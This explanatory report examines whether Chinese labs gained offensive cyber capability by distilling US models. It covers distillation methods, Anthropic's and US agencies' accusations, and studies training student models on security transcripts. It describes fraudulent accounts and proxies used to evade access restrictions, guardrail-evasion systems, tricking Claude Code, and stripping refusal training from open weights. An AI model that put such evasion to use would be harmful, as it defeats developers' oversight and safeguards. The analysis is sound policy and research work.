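# Whether Chinese AI models gain offensive cyber capability from the outputs of US models

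## What distillation is and what the concern claims

Distillation is a way of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. The idea is about twenty years old, and large AI companies routinely apply it to their own products. It has become a dispute between governments because US companies and agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of collecting answers in bulk from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (the models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and training rival models on them. Some of the accusers also warn that a student that learns from a US model may acquire skill at breaking into computer systems without the restraints that the US developer placed around that skill.

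### How distillation works

To distil a language model, a developer sends a large number of prompts to the teacher and stores each prompt with its answer as a training example. During training, the student is given a prompt and, word by word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the word the teacher wrote more probable. After enough examples, the student answers prompts of that kind much as the teacher would, including many that the developer never sent. Further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers is called supervised fine-tuning.

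Distillation can begin on a small scale. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model to assemble 10,750 bilingual examples. They then used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer to a hard question once and can train on it as often as it likes.

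Distillation originally used more than the teacher's answers. According to the history in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model in 2006 to mimic the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea at Google and gave it its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for all the classes ("soft targets"). The probabilities for the wrong classes contain information that a student trained only on the correct label would miss. For example, a good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being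 a carrot.

A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities qᵢ:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities grow large enough to influence training. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at the same high temperature, but runs at a temperature of 1 after training.

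Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when they trained it in the ordinary way, without the techniques that had helped the large one generalise, and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. The resulting network too rarely classified images as 3s, but after they corrected a single parameter, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. That figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the correction by looking at test performance. The smaller network had learned the shape of a 3 from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

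A company that queries Claude or GPT over the internet gets less information from the teacher. At each step the teacher computes a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of many thousands, but the company receives only the chosen entry, or at most a few of the runners-up as well. The experiment with the missing threes is therefore weak evidence about what a student can learn from text alone. However, text can be long, and a worked solution to a hard problem records a series of decisions that the student can imitate. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that one common use of distillation today is to produce training data, which is somewhat different from what the Google researchers had in mind.

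Nor does the student have to copy answers. CNAS (2026), in *Adversarial Distillation*, a paper from a Washington think tank, lists four uses for a teacher's outputs:

- as new training material, such as invented tasks and scenarios with their solutions
- as a source of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer (many US developers hide these from customers, partly for this reason)
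- as a filter, where the teacher removes errors and duplicates from data that the developer already has
- as a grader in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem many times and a checker or another model scores each attempt

A strong teacher model is most clearly useful for grading the student model's work. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but a developer needs a highly capable model to judge whether the student has translated an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking anything.

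Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's parameters. Toner told the senators that nobody can use it to steal a model wholesale, and that it speeds up or replaces certain stages of a longer training process. However, the student's performance is not strictly limited by the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* cites work in which students outperformed teachers of the same design.

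### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Developers distil their own models because small models cost less to run. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner noted. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts as long as they are not building a competitor. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions, according to CNAS. The US government does not object to distillation itself. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, acknowledges in its opening lines that distillation is legitimate and useful.

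When distillation is unauthorised, it is usually because a contract forbids it. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also offers no commercial access to Claude in China, as it explains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), so a Chinese laboratory that trains a rival model on Claude's answers would break both the training restriction and the regional one.

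Whether it would also break the law is much less clear. The Straits Times says flatly that distillation is not illegal. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that it is a novel question whether model outputs collected this way count as trade secrets. It suggests that the use of fraudulent credentials may be easier to prosecute.

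Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, industrial-scale efforts to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them without authorisation, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. CNAS prefers "adversarial distillation", which it defines as extraction at scale, through unauthorised access to US systems, for the benefit of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. That definition would exclude an American start-up that used the same false accounts to send the same prompts. "Unauthorised distillation" is more neutral, since it implies only that the provider did not permit the use.

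China rejects the US allegations as "unfounded accusations" and describes distillation as common industry practice, according to Financial Express. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators defended the technique in similar terms at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. According to the official, the regulators said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator to explain the boundary between ordinary use of foreign models and the organised collection of outputs for training, one person familiar with the discussions told Reuters.

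A student model learns the same things from a set of answers whether or not its developer had permission to collect them, so permission matters less to the question of cyber capability than one might think from the argument over it.

### Offensive cyber capability

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find software flaws, write working exploits and carry out intrusions. Suppose a company runs a file-sharing server that anyone on the internet can reach. An attacker studies the server's software and finds a flaw in how it checks the names of uploaded files, which allows a carefully chosen name to make the server run a command. He then writes an exploit, a short program that reliably takes advantage of the flaw, and runs it against the server to gain entry. He now controls one machine, probably with limited rights and nothing of value on it. He searches it for stored passwords,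 uses one to log in to a second machine, obtains administrator rights there and continues through the network until he reaches what he came for, such as customer records.

Real intrusions often skip part of this sequence. An attacker who has bought a stolen password needs no exploit, and one who uses a published flaw doesn't need to find his own. The steps also require different abilities, so a model may be good at one and poor at another. Finding a flaw requires reading code patiently, while moving through a network requires a long series of small decisions about an unfamiliar environment.

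The company's defenders need the same skills. To repair the flaw before an attacker finds it, they have to search the same code by much the same methods. They write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real and urgent, then run it again after the repair to check that it no longer works. Many organisations hire penetration testers, who carry out the entire intrusion with the owner's permission and then report how they did it. Permission is the difference between the tester and a criminal, and the exploit doesn't show whether its writer had it. Specialists call such work dual-use. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos Preview model reflects this difficulty. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept the model out of general release but made it available to selected organisations for defensive work.

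Hacking skills overlap with ordinary programming skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, run tools and work out why a program crashes already has much of what it needs to find vulnerabilities, even if nobody set out to teach it security.

### Open weights and safeguards

An open-weight model has parameters (also called weights) that anyone can download, run and modify. Ding and Anderson explain that such models appeal to hackers because hackers can run them on their own machines and alter their settings. The developer of a model available only over the internet can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for downloaded copies or recall them. Several of the companies that the US agencies accuse have released open-weight models, although Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series.

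Refusal training makes the model itself decline certain requests, such as writing an exploit for use against somebody else's server. Its effects are stored in the model's weights, so they remain when a developer publishes the weights, but a user who has the weights can remove those effects with further training.

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks forbidden ones. It normally runs on the developer's servers alongside the main model. A student model that learns from the main model's answers does not acquire the classifier.

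### The concern as four claims

The warning that distillation spreads offensive cyber capability combines four claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. Chinese laboratories collected the outputs of US models at scale.
2. Those outputs carry skill at attacking computer systems.
3. The student models are therefore better at attack than they would otherwise have been.
4. The student models lack the safeguards of their teachers.

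Public statements tend not to distinguish between these. In its announcement of the advisory, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA claims that distillation helps Chinese models close the gap with US ones and concludes that their progress "consequently" strengthens China's military and cyberattack capabilities. That may be right, but the conclusion depends on several intermediate steps.

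Most of what US companies and agencies have published, including Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 and the agencies' September advisory, concerns the collection of model outputs itself. Even very large collections would matter little for security if the prompts were about customer service or drafting contracts. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected targeted coding, tool use and "agentic" reasoning, in which a model works through many steps on its own. These skills are much closer to attack skill than contract drafting is, but they are not the same, and account logs cannot show how far they carry over to attacks.

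The claim that the students are better at attack as a result is the hardest to establish, because doing so requires comparing the existing model with one that nobody has built. Capability transfer is the part of a student's capability that it would lack if it had not been trained on the teacher's outputs. A Chinese model may be good at finding flaws because it learned from Claude, or because its developers trained it on published accounts of past flaws and on their own exercises. Its test scores would look the same in either case. Informed people disagree even about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' general ability. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, and Toner thought it unlikely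 to be the primary one.

The accusers differ in how strongly they claim that distillation removes safeguards. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models "unlikely to retain" them, while Just Security says more cautiously that they do not necessarily transfer. A White House memorandum of April 2026 also warned of lost guardrails, but the ones quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which has little to do with refusing to write an exploit. The developer of a distilled model can also add its own safeguards. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive abilities of recent models before releasing them. Conversely, a laboratory that had never distilled anything could release a capable model with no safeguards, and the danger to a hospital or a power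 company would be the same.

If Chinese models gain little offensive capability from US outputs, cutting Chinese laboratories off from those outputs would leave their models roughly as good at cyberattacks as before, even if it helped US companies commercially. If missing safeguards are the larger part of the problem, the risk depends more on what Chinese developers do before they release a model.

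The assessment covers the four claims in the order given, so it reports the measured capability of the Chinese models before discussing how much of that capability to credit to US models. It then describes how US developers make their models refuse offensive cyber requests and how they try to stop others from collecting those models' outputs.

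## What US companies and agencies say was extracted

Almost everything known about the collection of US models' outputs comes from the US government and the companies that sell those models. Both have described their evidence but have not published most of the underlying records. Some Chinese researchers have openly described which US model they queried and how they used its answers, but their projects were small.

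### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's app became the top free iPhone app. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies under investigation. The bans don't show who held the accounts or what the holders did with the answers.

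OpenAI made a more specific claim in February 2026, when it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", as quoted by Just Security. OpenAI could tell from its own records that a program rather than a person was sending requests, but it would need further evidence to say that DeepSeek's employees wrote the program. OpenAI was also describing a competitor to legislators who had an interest in acting on the claim.

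Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released information about "distillation attacks" in recent months. Lawfare reports that Google has cited one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figures are by far the largest and most detailed of the three.

### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is less than 1% of the total, but its effect may not have been small, because 150,000 exchanges is about fourteen times the number of examples that the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used to retrain Alibaba's model.

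Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with "high confidence". It used IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers at the laboratory through request metadata. The Moonshot metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans.

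This is good evidence of who was using Claude, if Anthropic has described it accurately. It is weaker evidence of what they wanted the answers for, because Anthropic cannot see a training run in Hangzhou or Shanghai and has to infer the purpose from the prompts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. That is not suspicious on its own, but Anthropic received tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A business that had built a data-analysis product on Claude would also send one template thousands of times, but it would have little need for hundreds of accounts unless it was in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access.

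Other prompts are harder to explain as ordinary use. The DeepSeek accounts asked Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produces reasoning traces in bulk. They had Claude grade answers against a rubric, as a scorer does in reinforcement learning. They also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

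The MiniMax figure is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. That looks like deliberate collection from the best available model, although programmers who like Claude also tend to switch to the newest version. The US agencies later reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. An engineer who has Claude fix a bug may be breaking Anthropic's rules without collecting training data, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 13 million exchanges were like this.

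Proxy services, which resell access to US models through networks of accounts, further complicate the count. Anthropic found one service that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers to make them harder to detect. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two to reach its figure of 16 million. It wrote that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available", but it did not include any of the account records, so outsiders cannot verify the figures.

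### Alibaba, Kimi K3 and the White House

The White House also made this accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios reported that day that the memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Kratsios attributed the campaigns to foreign entities "principally based in China" and said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. That number is similar to Anthropic's figure of 24,000 and may come from it.

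In a letter of 10 June 2026, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If Anthropic counted in the same way as before, the alleged campaign would have exceeded MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. The Next Web reports the claim without a figure or a method of attribution, making it the least detailed of the company statements.

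In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the month before, to train Kimi K3. He also described a "sophisticated" system for evading guardrails and usage restrictions, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. (CyberScoop dates the accusation to June, but Moonshot did not release K3 until 16 July.) The agencies repeated the charge in a technical assessment they issued in September.

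### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that covers more companies and more US models than any earlier accusation. The agencies assess that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using millions of requests. For most of these companies, the agencies list the US models and capabilities each targeted.

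Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models at software engineering and customer service, among other things. StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Z.AI concentrated on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and had collected billions of tokens of their output by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

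The agencies describe broadly the same access routes as Anthropic had: pools of shared accounts, cloud providers and other intermediaries, and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They add that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying per request.

The advisory is only partly independent confirmation of what Anthropic found. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies refer to industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The agencies also repeat two details from Anthropic's February post, MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's request that the model write out the reasoning behind an answer. The advisory's list of Moonshot's targets, as CyberScoop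 gives it, includes "agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, computer vision", and Anthropic had used nearly the same words. The agencies must have had other sources as well, since Anthropic cannot see requests to Gemini or Grok. But on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, their assessment may rest on some of the same records as Anthropic's statement.

The agencies conclude that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is doubtful evidence. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from US models would be a tiny fraction of the total. A small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal in the last stages of training, but its value then depends on what it contains and how the developer uses it.

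The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that this is a lesser charge than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory and treats the claim of awareness as the agencies' inference. CyberScoop goes further than the agencies' wording, reporting that Chinese leaders "tacitly encouraged" the practice.

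### Whether the dates fit

Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates, most clearly for DeepSeek. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews that spring, and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Four others came out after the agencies' own period, or at best on its edge: Grok 4 (July 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (both August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September).

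The discrepancy looks more like careless drafting than invention. DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for a series of updates, releasing a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and further versions of V3 through the rest of the year. If the agencies meant the whole series, the later US models could have contributed to the later versions, and only the phrase "mid-2025" would be wrong.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but most of the twelve models they list came out too late to support that argument. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, and only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time to help train V3. (OpenAI has never sold a model under exactly that name; the agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024.) Claude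 Sonnet 4.5 came out nine months after V3 was finished. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own. The agencies may still be right that DeepSeek used GPT-4o's answers and didn't count the expense.

Other entries have similar problems. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version of M2 could again explain the discrepancy. CyberScoop reports that the list for Moonshot contains 18 different US models, but two of the 18 entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same model, which Google nicknamed Nano Banana. Another entry, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have downloaded it, so its presence on the list is not evidence of unauthorised access.

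The release dates left little time for Moonshot to train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, but they don't rule it out. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 37 days later. Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to an earlier CyberScoop report. A model of that size normally takes months to train from scratch, so Fable 5's answers cannot have influenced most of K3's training. Moonshot could have used them in the final stages, where a developer needs far fewer examples and can complete a round of supervised fine-tuning in days. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a lab that already has accounts can start collecting answers from a new model almost immediately.

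The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3 could be true. The timing makes the stronger claim, that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable 5, much less plausible. Moonshot's statement that K3 still trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol doesn't settle the question, because one would expect that whether K3 was trained on Fable 5's outputs or developed independently.

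### The denials and the counter-charge

Moonshot denied the accusation about K3 and said the model was the result of proprietary innovations, according to a Reuters article in Military Times. That explanation doesn't rule out training the model partly on another model's answers. To address the accusation specifically, Moonshot would need to say whether its staff operated the accounts that the US side attributes to it, and what they did with the outputs. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reports.

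The Chinese government first responded directly to the charge against Moonshot through its Ministry of Commerce, which was answering a question about US threats of investigations and sanctions. The ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both claims can be true, because a company can distil its own models. After the advisory, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

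Beijing also accuses Washington of "hegemonism" in AI and says that US companies have engaged in similar practices. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, as OpenAI noted when it announced that it was withdrawing its models from the programming company Cursor. Engadget reported the admission alongside the advisory, which lists xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. CyberScoop adds that US developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations over the material they trained on. This makes it harder to present the practice as peculiar to China, though it has no bearing on whether Moonshot or DeepSeek did what the agencies allege.

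### Papers by researchers linked to the Chinese military

The same Reuters article is based on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, supplied part of the research, and its fellow Sunny Cheung analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links. These are separate from the 300 documents behind the Straits Times report. Published papers are better evidence than accusations in that their authors had no reason to exaggerate their dependence on a foreign model.

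One paper comes from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could work with sensitive military source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, presumably unclassified, and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

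A unit with a cyber-warfare mission used an American model's outputs to train its own model, which is the closest the published evidence comes to the concern about cyberattacks. But Reuters does not report that the unit trained its model to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. The American model, GPT-3.5, dates from 2022 and is very weak by current standards. Summarising code is also a common task in software maintenance, and could equally help someone looking for flaws in an unfamiliar program or a new employee maintaining an inherited one.

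In another paper, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate data to train a text classifier for monitoring social media and moderating content. The army's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to run on drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with a target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea. Reuters mentions no US teacher model in either of the last two cases. Engineers also use distillation to fit their own large models onto small computers, so 80 is an upper limit on the number of documents that involve the outputs of US models.

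Cheung takes a more serious view of the papers. He told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models and adapting them for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decision-making. He considers the reasoning more valuable than the answers because it is much harder to teach. The examples Reuters describes support his claim about surveillance better than his claims about the other two uses. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, was more reserved. He told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system but doesn't make its owner independent of frontier AI.

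Chinese military researchers worry about distillation too. In January 2026, a group at the Army Engineering University published a paper warning that an adversary could reverse-engineer a model from its public outputs, and proposed ways to mask the information those outputs reveal.

### The capabilities that the companies targeted

Anthropic and the agencies both listed the capabilities they believe each company was trying to acquire. The agencies' lists also include training methods, such as supervised fine-tuning, that could be used to teach a model almost anything.

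| Company | Targets according to Anthropic, February 2026 | Targets according to NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe alternatives to sensitive questions | Legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions, rule-driven API tasks, supervised fine-tuning |
| Moonshot AI | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision | Software engineering, mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
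| MiniMax | Agentic coding, tool use | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Not among the three accused | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, creation of images and characters, training methods |
| StepFun | Not among the three accused | Coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | Not among the three accused | Step-by-step reasoning |

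Neither column lists offensive cyber work. The longer accounts by SecureWorld and CyberInsider, which cover the advisory from the accusations to the recommended defences, do not list it among the targets either. The agencies do say that the companies extracted "restricted" capabilities, which Help Net Security explains as reasoning, coding and other specialised functions. "Restricted" refers to limits on who may copy these capabilities and does not imply that they are dangerous.

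This absence is informative because the accusers had good reason to mention attack skill if they had seen anyone collecting it. Anthropic and the NSA both warned of cyberattacks when they published their accusations, and a log full of requests for exploits would have been the best illustration. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that represents large US developers, also treats "the rise of adversarial distillation" as worsening the cyber risks of advanced models. All three claim that distillation in general increases the danger from cyberattacks, which is different from claiming that a laboratory set out to extract hacking skill.

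However, the categories are broad enough to include some cyber-related material. "Software engineering" might cover finding and repairing security flaws, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published a breakdown showing how much of the traffic did. Companies may also withhold details they consider sensitive. US models would often have refused requests for exploits, so a laboratory that made such requests would have had less to collect.

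The allegation about Fable 5 is the most important one here. According to Engadget, Anthropic created Fable to offer the public some of the capabilities of its restricted Mythos model. If Moonshot did collect a significant amount of Fable 5's output, it was learning from a model closely related to one of the most capable hacking models, even if all its prompts were about ordinary programming.

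## How attack skill could pass through a model's outputs

Because programming and hacking skills overlap, a student model could get better at attack without ever seeing an exploit. Attack skill could reach it in four ways:

- answers to security questions, which contain facts and techniques
- transcripts of ordinary programming, which record working habits that an attacker also needs
- exercises and grades, which the student's developer uses in reinforcement learning
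- reasoning traces, which record why the teacher took each step

A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a task, including each command it issued, what the computer returned and what the model did next. The best evidence on whether attack skill can pass through a model's outputs comes from researchers who openly trained student models and published the results. Most of those students were far smaller than Kimi K3.

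### Answers to security questions

The simplest method is to ask the teacher how a certain kind of flaw works and train the student on the explanation. The student learns terminology, common types of flaw and the names of tools. Most of this is already public, in textbooks, vulnerability databases and the write-ups that contestants publish after hacking competitions, so training on the open internet already covers much of it. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included security questions in a training set but took the answers from sources such as vulnerability reports and test results, and used a language model only to phrase the questions and answers.

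Knowing facts about security also contributes less to attack skill than one might expect. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a finding from CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 security tests, that a model's knowledge of security did not translate into an ability to attack or defend. A model may explain a memory error correctly and still fail to trigger one in a program it has never seen. US models are also most likely to refuse to give the answers that would help an attacker most, such as a working exploit for a particular product.

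### Transcripts of security work

A student model can learn more from a record of a model doing security work. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much students learned this way, each by fine-tuning a student on a teacher model's successful attempts at security tasks.

The two earliest studies used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a purpose-built program to find hidden text, the flag. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 play both the hacker and the computer under attack, basing the computer's responses on human write-ups of past competitions instead of running a real program. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same researchers, replaced the simulation with 658 challenges that did run. Training on 486 transcripts from these challenges produced nearly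 as large a gain as training on 9,464 simulated ones.

The average gain in *Cyber-Zero*, from 22% to 33% of challenges solved, depends heavily on easy puzzles. The largest student went from 66% to 82% on challenges written for high-school students, but only from two to seven of the 40 taken from professional competitions. Some of what the student learned was human expertise that the teacher had turned into a worked example, since models solved an average of 217 of the 658 challenges when the researchers gave them human write-ups as hints, up from 168. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises the concern that the flag proves an attempt succeeded but nobody checks how, so a student can learn from a lucky shortcut as readily as from a sound method.

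Both studies that used US teachers tested the repair of real software. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded Claude Opus 4.5 repairing known vulnerabilities and trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 4,000 of the transcripts. Most of the researchers work at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, so this is an openly published case of researchers in China training a Chinese model on a US model's security work. Qwen's success rate rose from 5% to 36%, close to Claude's 41%. The work was defensive, but the task descriptions described symptoms, as a user's complaint would, so the model had to find the flaw before repairing it, and an attacker also has to find the flaw first.

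In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) planted 1,034 vulnerabilities in 80 open-source projects and recorded OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini repairing them. They used the transcripts to train Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, then trained another copy of Gemma on its own successful repairs. On a test of 150 real vulnerabilities, the original Gemma repaired 87, the copy trained on its own repairs 97, and the copy trained on GPT's 109. Gemma therefore gained almost half as much from its own repairs as from GPT's, even though it had produced fewer transcripts to train on.

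Yang and colleagues came closest to testing attack on real software. Their benchmark, CyberGym, consists of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to construct an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw is an early step towards an exploit, but crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. The researchers gave GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities, and trained a large Qwen model on only the attempts that worked. The Qwen model nearly doubled its score and overtook GLM. It also followed much the same procedure without being shown the written version.

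| Study | Teacher | Student | Transcripts | Test | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, *Cyber-Zero* | DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 | Attack, practice challenges | 22.0% → 33.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder (Chinese) | Qwen3-32B | 486 | Attack, practice challenges | 22.0% → 31.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 (US) | Qwen3-32B | About 4,000 | Repair, real software | 5.3% → 35.8% |
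| Lbath and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini (US) | Gemma 4 31B | 1,194 | Repair, real software | 58.0% → 72.7% |
| Lbath and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B itself (US) | Gemma 4 31B | 880 | Repair, real software | 58.0% → 64.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | GLM 5.2 (Chinese) | Qwen 3.5 397B | – | Triggering flaws, real software | 29.6% → 58.1% |

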